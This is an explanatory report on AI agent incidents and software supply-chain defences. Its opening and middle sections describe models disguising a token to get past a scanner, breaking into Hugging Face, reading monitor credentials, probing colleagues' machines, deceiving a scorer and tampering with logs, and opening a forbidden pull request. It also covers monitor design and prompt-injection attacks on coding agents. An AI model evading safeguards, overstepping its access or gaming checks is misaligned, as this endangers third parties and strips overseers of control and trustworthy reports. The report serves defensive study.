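In one of these incidents, checking each action separately wasn't enough. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from an evaluation server, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then disguised the token to get around the scanner, and said so both to its user and in its reasoning. A scanner that looks only for tokens might miss the disguised one, but monitoring the whole sequence can also use the blocked attempt and the model's own explanation as evidence.

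OpenAI's new monitor reviews the agent's sequence of actions as it unfolds. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so it is hard to tell how well the monitor works.

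Some of the missed cases also seem too serious for the "low severity" label. In one, the model logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried to get into other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the weeks since, though it can report only what it noticed. It also says it has tuned the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how many there were.

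### Warnings that didn't stop OpenAI's research agents

On the day OpenAI published this account, it discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring of reasoning on employees' use of coding agents and had given less attention to training and evaluation, where the attack began.

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring in its research environment worked better than the outcome suggests. After the alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They had enough information to act on, but let the run continue.

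The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC and concerned a later group of agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders acted on it, but they didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five hours later. OpenAI found that in the meantime the agents had read 956 secrets, gained full control of a host machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but an agent that can access its monitor may be able to interfere with it.

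In August OpenAI announced that it would extend AI monitoring to all workloads in which a model has tools, including training and evaluation. The monitors examine the agent's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is an important change, because the run on June 27 had continued by default. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

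OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach and discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and doesn't say how many other alarms the monitor would have raised in the same week. Preventing the breach would also have depended on the team stopping the run.

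### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company already monitored its internal coding agents but had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts.

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations. The classifier looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's July monitor left the decision to the user, who might be impatient for a result.

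Checking for unexpected internet access is sensible because a monitor can flag a connection without working out what the model believed or intended. In Anthropic's July incidents, models that had been told they were offline attacked real companies, which they mistook for part of the exercise.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These findings are useful because Anthropic can correct the mistakes before a more persistent model exploits them.

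Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to continuously monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to give the monitor a written statement of what the exercise permits. AISI's July instructions set no limits on use of the public internet, so a monitor given only those instructions would have had to judge without guidance whether opening a pull request broke the rules.

### When the reasoning stops being informative

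Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. These attempts included tampering with their own outputs and message logs, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

However, an intact log can still mislead if it accurately records a falsified command result. Some of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read contained such results.

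Training can make the reasoning less informative. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the reasoning for this reason, but discovered that it had accidentally trained on it in a fraction of its runs. When Anthropic added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

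OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Operators who use such a model have to rely more on the record of its actions.

### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face, the victim, had no access to the agents' reasoning, but it could monitor its own servers. Its system collects security signals from across the company, and a language model separates likely attacks from routine noise. Hugging Face says it found the break-in through connections between several of these signals. A small open-source project couldn't easily do the same, because the relevant records are usually on GitHub's or a registry's servers.

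Hugging Face doesn't give an exact time of detection. It says the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and according to OpenAI's timeline, they obtained the first secrets early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

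AI also helped with the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, identify stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Other defenders would be wise to have such a model ready before an attack, since a supplier's filter may block investigators as well as intruders.

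### How long discovery took

The delays in the table run from the first known action to the first alarm, except where it says otherwise.

| Incident | Delay | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Junk packages on RubyGems | About a week; about four months to link them to OpenAI | Outsiders in both cases |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server in June | About a day | Ordinary security monitoring |
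| Hugging Face break-in, discovered by Hugging Face | About two days | AI-assisted monitoring of its own systems |
| Hugging Face break-in, linked by OpenAI to its agents | About nine days | Ordinary security monitoring, then information from Hugging Face |
| AISI's test agents | At most about three days | A stranger on GitHub, then AISI's network monitoring |
| Anthropic's three breaches | About three months for the earliest | A transcript review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

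No AI monitor watching the agent raised the first alarm in any of these cases. This is weak evidence of how well such monitors work, because the operators mostly weren't using them on these runs. The table also leaves out any attack that a monitor stopped early, which an operator might never announce.

OpenAI could have taken longer than nine days to learn that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Willison notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face again three days later and asked it to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked because of the attack.

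Anthropic's three months are harder to excuse, because the evidence was in its own transcripts and was quick to find. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, after covering 141,006 runs. Software must have done most of the sorting, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it was a language model. Only six runs were involved, so checking a small sample would probably have missed them.

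Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, without identifying the publisher as an AI agent, but some systems had already run it.

Even a quick discovery can come too late if the agent has already published something. OpenAI confirms that its long-running model opened a public pull request, contrary to its instructions, and says it closed the request quickly. Other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one submitted by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

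## How far AI detectors can be relied on: errors, workload and shared mistakes

Any AI detector misses some attacks and flags some harmless work, whether it reviews pull requests, scans packages or monitors agents. Detector developers usually report these errors as percentages, but maintainers have to deal with a number of alerts each week, and that number depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

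### Why most alerts can be false

Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious, follows from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of all items that are malicious:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{detection rate} \times \text{share malicious}}{\text{detection rate} \times \text{share malicious} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{share harmless}}$$

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 pull requests a week, and five of them are malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate will flag 4.75 of the five on average. If it also flags 1% of the 9,995 harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms. The company then gets about 105 alerts a week, with a precision (the share of alerts that are real) of 4.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it gets about 15 alerts and the precision rises to 32%.

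The table varies the same example.

| Malicious pull requests per 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1% | 105 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 105 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 15 | 32% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.03% | 8 | 61% |
| 50 | 95% | 1% | 147 | 32% |

Catching every attack barely improves precision, because nearly all alerts come from harmless pull requests. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth improves it far more. Precision also rises sharply when attacks become ten times as common, so an alert deserves more attention during a known campaign than in a quiet week. The 0.03% row uses the false-alarm rate that Datadog reported for BewAIre, but 61% isn't an estimate of BewAIre's precision, because Datadog hasn't published how many of its pull requests are malicious.

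A detector with a precision of 4.5% is still useful. In the first row, one pull request in 2,000 is malicious, compared with one in 22 among the alerts, so a security team that can examine only 105 changes closely should choose the flagged ones. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing 105 alerts takes about 26 hours a week, and reviewing 15 takes less than four.

In a small project, false alarms add little work, but after enough of them the maintainer may not read the next warning carefully. If the project receives 20 pull requests a week and the same share are malicious, it can expect one attack in roughly two years. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the maintainer will see about 20 false alarms in that time, or one every five weeks.

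### What false alarms cost curl

The best-documented example of this burden comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Strangers have been sending the project vulnerability reports written with AI, and somebody has to check each one, much as they would a detector's alert. The share that the maintainers confirm as vulnerabilities corresponds to a detector's precision.

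From April 2019, curl offered rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them for many projects. By January 2026 the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. The maintainers confirmed more than 15% of reports in the programme's earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed the fall partly on reports that an AI had made up and partly on people who exaggerated their findings.

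That is close to the 4.5% in the example above, and far fewer than 105 alerts a week were enough to exhaust the team. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve HackerOne reports in one week, none of which the team had confirmed. He felt he had done nothing else all week, although some useful reports arrived by other routes. In January, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, seven reports came in within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after much work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability.

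The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January to remove the incentive for careless reports. Later reports were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, puts the share of reports confirmed at about 15 to 16%, roughly what it was before the flood.

The workload nevertheless grew. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. For each confirmed vulnerability, somebody has to write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. A smaller share of the reports were wrong, but there were more reports overall, and the correct ones took longer to deal with.

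In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%. They classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

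Of the 45 reports, 40 wrongly claimed a vulnerability, but 41 correctly identified a problem in the code. Stenberg considers the reports good but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often, and he notes that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. A detector of malicious code must similarly distinguish odd code from hostile code, and its measured precision will depend on where the people checking its alerts draw that line.

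Ignoring such a scanner would also risk missing serious flaws. Before curl joined the service, an Anthropic researcher used the service to find a flaw in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours of the September 15 report, rated its severity as high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had written that curl's last flaw of that severity dated from October 2023.

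Since October 26, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly, and keeps only the more serious ones private. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on the open reports and help with the fixes. He accepts the risk that attackers will read them too, because the team can't keep up otherwise. When he wrote about the scanner's 45 findings, eleven of the reported bugs still needed attention, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if later findings were equally minor. He says invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

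Curl's experience is an imperfect guide to how much work a malicious-code detector would create. HackerOne's figures showed that curl was receiving more noise than comparable projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails, whose report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. A confirmed attack may also be quicker to handle than a confirmed vulnerability, since a maintainer can refuse a malicious pull request. A false alarm may be more awkward than a false vulnerability report, because it accuses a contributor of malice. Curl also couldn't stop strangers from sending it reports, whereas maintainers can switch off a detector they installed themselves. If they switch it off or stop reading its alerts, it no longer helps them catch attacks, however well it did in tests.

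### When an attacker keeps trying

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. If a detector has a 5% chance of missing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of catching all of 20 attempts is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose a detector always misses the same 5% of attacks and always catches the rest. Someone who resubmits an attack it catches, without changing it, will fail every time. A language model's verdict can vary from one run to the next, so resubmitting may help a little, but usually less than it would if attempts were independent, when 20 tries would give a 64% chance of success.

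A sensible attacker, however, learns from each failure and changes the attack. Sharma describes hackerbot-claw as refining its approach with each attempt at awesome-go. Someone who can run the same detector privately can test attacks until one gets past it, then make a single public attempt. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks understates the chance that the detector will miss that attempt.

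The choice of model matters a great deal when a detector also has to resist instructions planted in the material it reads. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker has a 58.4% chance of a successful prompt injection within ten attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and a 21.7% chance within 100 attempts against the larger Opus 4.6. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 8% for Haiku and 0.2% for Opus. Cheap models are attractive as first filters because a first filter has to read everything, but that includes anything an attacker has written to manipulate it.

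If the project blocks an account as soon as the detector catches it, the attacker must succeed on the first attempt, and the probability of success falls from 64% back to 5%. This works only if the attacker can't come back. LWN reports that Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI-written reports to curl, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. An attacker with 20 accounts has a 64% chance of success again, and the November campaign on GitHub had thousands of hijacked accounts.

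Automatic blocking would also affect honest contributors. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who submits 100 harmless pull requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming again that the errors are independent. The most active volunteers would therefore be the most likely to be blocked. A person should confirm an alert before the project blocks anyone, although the delay gives a fast attacker more time to act.

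Repeated attempts also warn the defenders, because an attacker who makes 20 attempts against this detector will set off 19 alerts on average. A maintainer who sees even a few of these alerts knows that somebody is attacking the project and can stop accepting changes from strangers for a while.

### Detectors that miss the same attacks

Adding a second detector can reduce misses, but the benefit depends on how often both detectors miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. In general, the share that gets past both is the first detector's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the attacks that the first one missed*. Those attacks are probably harder than average. If the second detector misses half of them, 5% of all attacks get past both, and if it misses all of them, 10% do, the same as with one detector.

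This assumes that the maintainer responds when either detector raises an alert, which also increases false alarms. If each detector independently flags 1% of harmless changes, together they flag almost 2%. Responding only when both raise an alert would cut this to 0.01%, but an attack would then get through if either detector missed it, raising the combined miss rate to 19%.

It therefore matters how similar language models' errors are, and multiple-choice exams provide a good deal of evidence on this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

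Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. A project that buys the two best detectors on the market may therefore find that they share more mistakes than it expected.

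Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The marking model tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the overrating was often especially large for models from its own company. A model reviewing a change written by a related AI agent could overrate the change in a similar way.

More recent results also suggest that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 63. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time.

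*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on a much smaller sample of 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently when asked repeatedly, so neither consistency nor agreement between models from different companies was a reliable sign of a correct answer. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

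None of these percentages can be used directly in the calculation for two detectors, which depends on how often both miss the same attack. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong can still choose different answers, whereas two detectors that both miss an attack always agree, because a detector has only two possible verdicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure, the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. For two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, that ratio would be about 5% if their misses were independent and 100% if they were identical.

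These studies used exam questions, and nobody has shown that mistakes overlap as much on malicious code. The closest evidence from code is one case, described earlier, in which a bug report led an AI system to remove a security fix from Django. Four different checks missed the problem, including CodeQL, which isn't a language model.

Detectors are more likely to make different mistakes when they examine different evidence. Lily, for example, runs the changed program instead of reading its code. It misses some attacks, such as those on build workflows, but not necessarily the same ones a language model misses. If a project can run only two detectors, one that reads the code and one that runs it are probably better than two language models. Nobody has measured how often such a pair misses the same attacks.

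In the Colombian results, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. An exam candidate with 15 conflicting answers doesn't know which to believe, whereas a maintainer with 15 detectors can investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. But the maintainer would then have to check the false alarms of all 15, and because attacks are rare, this would take a lot of work for each attack found.

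### The argument over relying on AI detectors

The most common argument for AI detectors is that people can't keep up with automated attackers. Sharma argues that manual controls won't stop a bot that scans repositories continuously, so projects need automated ones. Hamsen and colleagues write that attackers are adopting language models and defenders must do the same to keep pace. No security team could closely study every pull request at a company the size of Datadog.

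The argument for automation is sound, but it doesn't show that the automation has to be an AI detector. The product that Sharma's company promotes in the same article blocks unexpected network connections from build workflows without having to recognise an attack. At Datadog, BewAIre's alerts came too late to prevent hackerbot-claw's attack, and fixed limits on the workflow contained it. Hamsen and colleagues also recommend combining detection with strict permissions, and advise developers to treat a language model's output as untrusted, just as they would a stranger's pull request title. By that standard, an AI reviewer's approval alone shouldn't be enough to merge a change.

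Still, fixed limits wouldn't have alerted Datadog to the attack. They also do little against a malicious pull request that a maintainer willingly merges. To catch that kind of attack, a person or a tool has to judge the change itself.

An attack described by Mozilla's 0DIN programme is a reason not to leave that judgement to the coding agent. In *clone this repo and i own your machine*, a developer asks Claude Code to get a project running. The program stops with an error message that recommends a setup command, and Claude Code runs the command as routine troubleshooting. The command fetches and executes text controlled by the attacker, which gives the attacker access to the developer's computer. TechRadar's *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* reports that every visible file passed ordinary review and that scanners detected only a normal internet lookup.

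Claude Code was trying to set up a project, and nobody had asked it to look for malice. A separate detector with that one job might have questioned a setup script that runs whatever it downloads. Claude also refused all four of hackerbot-claw's planted instructions, so its judgement has some value. But a developer can't tell in advance whether an agent will refuse a malicious command or run it, and accepting the command helps the agent finish the setup. According to OffSeq's summary, 0DIN recommends that agents show the user the full chain of setup commands before running them. This would give developers a chance to notice the download, but only if they read the prompts before approving them.

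Projects that run several AI checks in a row face a different criticism, illustrated by a satire in which a malicious package passes seven AI checks, nearly all of which assume that another one has read the code. The Django patch shows that the satire has some basis, and the evidence on shared errors explains why more checks of the same kind may add little. Extra layers can still save people a lot of work, as long as nobody treats the number of approvals as a measure of the strength of the evidence. In Datadog's tests, the second AI stage removed all 17 of the first stage's false alarms, although it caught no additional attacks.

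Volunteers have a more practical objection. Stenberg writes that curl doesn't have "the bandwidth, manpower or even will" to handle an endless stream of reports, and he doubts that many other projects could. He has also asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he has little hope that they will. Curl is better off than most projects because support contracts already pay for some people to work on it full time.

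The software may cost less than the time people spend reading its results. Sharma reports that one of the Claude reviews that caught hackerbot-claw's planted instructions took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. At that price, a project with 20 pull requests a week would pay about $400 a year, a real expense for an unpaid maintainer but one a sponsor could easily cover. Anthropic runs OSS Scanner on its own machines. Neither arrangement pays for the time of the person who reads the results, which is what curl ran out of first.

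Suppliers could take over some of that work by checking alerts before passing them on. They could also keep the alerts short, since Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. A registry or platform could check each alert once, so that a thousand projects using the same package don't each have to investigate it. Maintainers would still have to decide about changes to their own projects, because an outsider often can't tell whether a strange change was intended.

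## Defences that do not have to recognise an attack

A workflow whose token can only read a repository can't push a malicious commit, even if every detector and maintainer misses the attack. Limits like this contained hackerbot-claw at Datadog. They produce few alerts to check, but somebody has to set them up, and some interfere with ordinary work.

Robinson's OpenSSF advisory of March 1, 2026 on hackerbot-claw mostly recommends such limits. It advises projects to keep outside code away from their secrets, give each token as few rights as possible, require approval before outsiders' workflows run, and have a trusted maintainer review every change to the workflow files. GitHub, npm and PyPI have since built some of this advice into their services.

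### Running outside code without the project's rights

A project can split its automation into two workflows. One tests the pull request's code with a read-only token and no secrets. The other has the rights to publish but never runs that code. A hostile test script can still run, but it can't steal credentials that would let an attacker change the repository or publish.

A volunteer has to do the splitting. It also makes some useful jobs awkward, such as a test-coverage report that needs access to a private registry (GitHub, 2026). The split does not protect against malicious code that a maintainer merges.

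GitHub has gradually made unsafe workflows harder to create. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) dealt with old branches, where an attacker could still trigger a vulnerable workflow after the project had fixed it on its main branch. On June 18, 2026, GitHub released version 7 of checkout, the component that most workflows use to fetch code. This version blocks workflows that have the project's rights from fetching a stranger's pull request, unless the maintainer turns the protection off.

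GitHub says the refusal doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code with another command, or workflows that start when someone posts a comment. Hackerbot-claw started its attacks on Microsoft and akri with a comment.

### Why AsyncAPI's weakness was still open

AsyncAPI maintains an open specification and tools that generate code from it. On July 14, 2026, an attacker opened 37 pull requests in its generator repository. According to Wiz (2026), nearly all of them tried to add a fake charity page and were decoys for one that exploited a workflow. That workflow ran on the pull_request_target trigger and built documentation previews using the pull request's own code. The attacker then used the project's automation account, asyncapi-bot, to release five malicious versions of packages with over three million combined weekly downloads. AsyncAPI calls the decoys AI spam, but nobody has identified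 an AI agent as the attacker.

The project knew about the weakness before the attack. Microsoft reports that someone examined it with a proof of concept on April 29, and that a fix proposed on May 17 was still under review when the attack came eight weeks later. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) assesses that the attacker used this publicly disclosed flaw. If so, the discussion of the fix may have helped the attacker while the project was still vulnerable.

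AsyncAPI had also had an earlier warning. Aikido found a similar flaw in another of its workflows, added in September 2025, which the project removed after the Shai-Hulud worm attacked it. Wiz's *M-Red-Team* reports no direct connection between the two compromises. The preview workflow was either missed in that clean-up or added later. Either way, nobody was routinely checking for the pattern.

AsyncAPI says the fix was in its backlog but doesn't explain why nobody merged it. It probably waited because volunteers had other pull requests to review, the fix needed a reviewer who understood the workflow, and nothing looked broken in the meantime. AsyncAPI now promises such fixes the highest priority, which will work only if someone has time to review them. The maintainers could also have switched off the preview in April, which would have removed a convenience for contributors, and reviewed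 the fix when they had time.

Version 7 of GitHub's checkout action might have prevented the attack on AsyncAPI. It blocks the kind of commit that the preview workflow fetched, and it had been available for almost four weeks. GitHub had planned to extend the block to older versions on July 16, two days after the attack.

Faster detection would have been of limited help. The maintainers noticed the flood at 05:28 UTC and found the malicious pull request at 06:09, an hour before the first malicious package appeared. But asyncapi-bot kept its rights until 08:40, and all five versions had been published by then.

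### Tokens that can do less

The asyncapi-bot account had administrator access across the whole organisation, and the branch rules didn't apply to administrators. The attacker could therefore move to a second repository and push 11 commits there without review. A token limited to the generator repository would have prevented that, but not the three malicious packages built from the generator. AsyncAPI is replacing the bot's token with credentials that each cover one repository, and will apply its branch rules to administrators.

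Robinson recommends read-only access as the default. A maintainer has to spend an afternoon or so finding out what each workflow needs, and a wrong guess can break the next release. Short-lived tokens also help. The token that hackerbot-claw took from awesome-go expired after about an hour, whereas Cline's npm token still worked six days after Cline thought it had been replaced.

A short-lived credential offers no protection if the attacker is already on the machine when it arrives. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. traeai's *Postmortem*, which summarises TanStack's own account, says the attackers stole no npm tokens. TanStack used trusted publishing, which relies on short-lived credentials. GitLab explains that the attackers combined an unsafe pull_request_target workflow with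 a poisoned cache, then read the credential from the build machine's memory.

### What signed provenance proves

The malicious TanStack packages also carried valid provenance, which is a signed record of a package's build, including the repository, commit and workflow. Provenance is useful against an attacker who builds a package elsewhere and uploads it with a stolen token. For example, a user who accepted only releases from Cline's own workflow could have refused the unauthorised version 2.3.0.

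The TanStack attack was part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm and PyPI in April and May 2026. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* attributes it to TeamPCP. The worm controlled the machine that built the packages, so it could use the workflow's own identity to get a valid signature at Build Level 3, a demanding level of the SLSA framework. Anyone who checked the signature would have found the correct project and workflow.

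At AsyncAPI, the attacker didn't need to take the publishing credential. The attacker pushed code, and the normal release workflow built, signed and published it. Microsoft notes that the provenance records correctly identified the repository and commit. However, no maintainer had authorised that commit, and provenance records don't show whether a commit was authorised.

Provenance takes little effort to add once a project publishes through a supported workflow, but it is still uncommon. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation, its form of signed provenance. A developer who accepted only uploads with attestations would have had to reject most new releases.

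InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the compromise from outside researchers and has since removed the unsafe workflow patterns and emptied its caches. By then the worm had reached other organisations, including Grafana Labs. Investigators hired by Grafana Labs found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

### Human approval before a run or a release

GitHub can hold a first-time contributor's workflows until a maintainer approves them, as it did with the Mythos 5 agent's pull request to myNetwork. This takes maintainers a few clicks and delays newcomers. The main danger is assuming that it covers everything. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* warns that maintainers can easily believe it applies to pull_request_target workflows, which it doesn't. Cloud Posse's policy required approvals, but one such workflow remained in its documentation repository until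 a researcher reported it.

Approval can also come just before publication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced on May 22 that npm packages can wait in a queue until a maintainer approves them with a second authentication factor. If a project allows its build workflow only to submit packages to this queue, an attacker who controls the workflow can't publish without a maintainer's approval.

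A maintainer can refuse a queued package without finding the malware in it, by noticing that nobody had planned a release. With a queue, AsyncAPI's first three packages would have arrived while the maintainers were already investigating an attack, and the maintainers would almost certainly have refused them. AsyncAPI lists the lack of a release check among the causes of the incident, but none of the four changes it has announced adds one.

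Approving every release is a chore for a project that publishes several times a week, and some maintainers will start approving out of habit. If a project's only maintainer is on holiday, urgent fixes will have to wait. The approval queue also can't stop attackers who publish their own packages or who, like Jia Tan, are maintainers themselves.

### Exact versions and a waiting period

Users of a compromised project can protect themselves by pinning their dependencies to exact versions, so that a new release can't enter their builds until somebody changes the version. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that the Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx were compromised because they referred to Trivy's workflow component by a changeable label. Robinson's advisory had recommended using a commit's unique hash instead, 18 days before the March attack on Trivy.

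The same problem affects add-ons for AI agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script passes review but installs the newest version of a dependency every time it runs. The author can publish a malicious version of that dependency later, when nobody is reviewing the script. Pinning the dependency to one version would prevent this with almost no effort.

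Updating fixed versions takes work, though. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) found that about one commit in six in GCToolkit, an open-source Java library, was a routine update proposed by Dependabot. Fixed versions can also keep out safety improvements. GitHub planned to extend the checkout refusal to older versions, but not for workflows that name an exact version, so the most careful projects have to make that upgrade themselves.

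Pinning a package by version number alone used to offer less protection on PyPI than it seemed to, because anyone with publishing rights could add a new file to a years-old release, and some users of that release might then have installed it. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method, but on July 8, 2026 it merged a change that rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Few maintainers will mind, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added support for Python 3.14 to a release older than that.

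A waiting period works well with fixed versions because it keeps the next update from being a malicious one. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) reports that since July 14, 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the three days on a review of 21 incidents and says the wait could have filtered out most of the malicious releases that registries withdrew quickly. AsyncAPI's malicious packages, for instance, were available for just over four hours.

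Waiting before installing a new release still depends on somebody else recognising the attack. If nobody examined new releases, waiting would only postpone the damage. Scanners can examine a release without installing it, so detection doesn't depend on early victims. But a three-day wait wouldn't have helped against the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month. Dependabot's wait also doesn't apply when a developer or an agent installs a package directly. Microsoft recommends a separate npm setting for that.

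### Advice and defaults

Dependabot's waiting period had been available as an option since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Ten months after the option appeared, 135 of them (9%) had turned it on. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checking tool. None of the 135 had dropped it completely by the end of the study, so its drawbacks seem to have been tolerable for those who tried it.

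Only 9% of well-known projects have adopted a measure that takes almost no effort, so advice won't persuade many volunteers to adopt it. The changes that need no action from maintainers are therefore more valuable than the optional ones.

| Date in 2026 | Platform | Change | What a project has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | npm | Releases can wait for a maintainer's approval | Change its release workflow |
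| June 18 | GitHub | Checkout version 7 refuses outside code in common unsafe setups | Upgrade |
| July 8 | PyPI | No new files for releases older than 14 days | Nothing |
| July 14 | GitHub | Dependabot waits three days | Nothing |
| July 16 (planned) | GitHub | Older versions of checkout get the same refusal | Nothing, unless it names an exact version |
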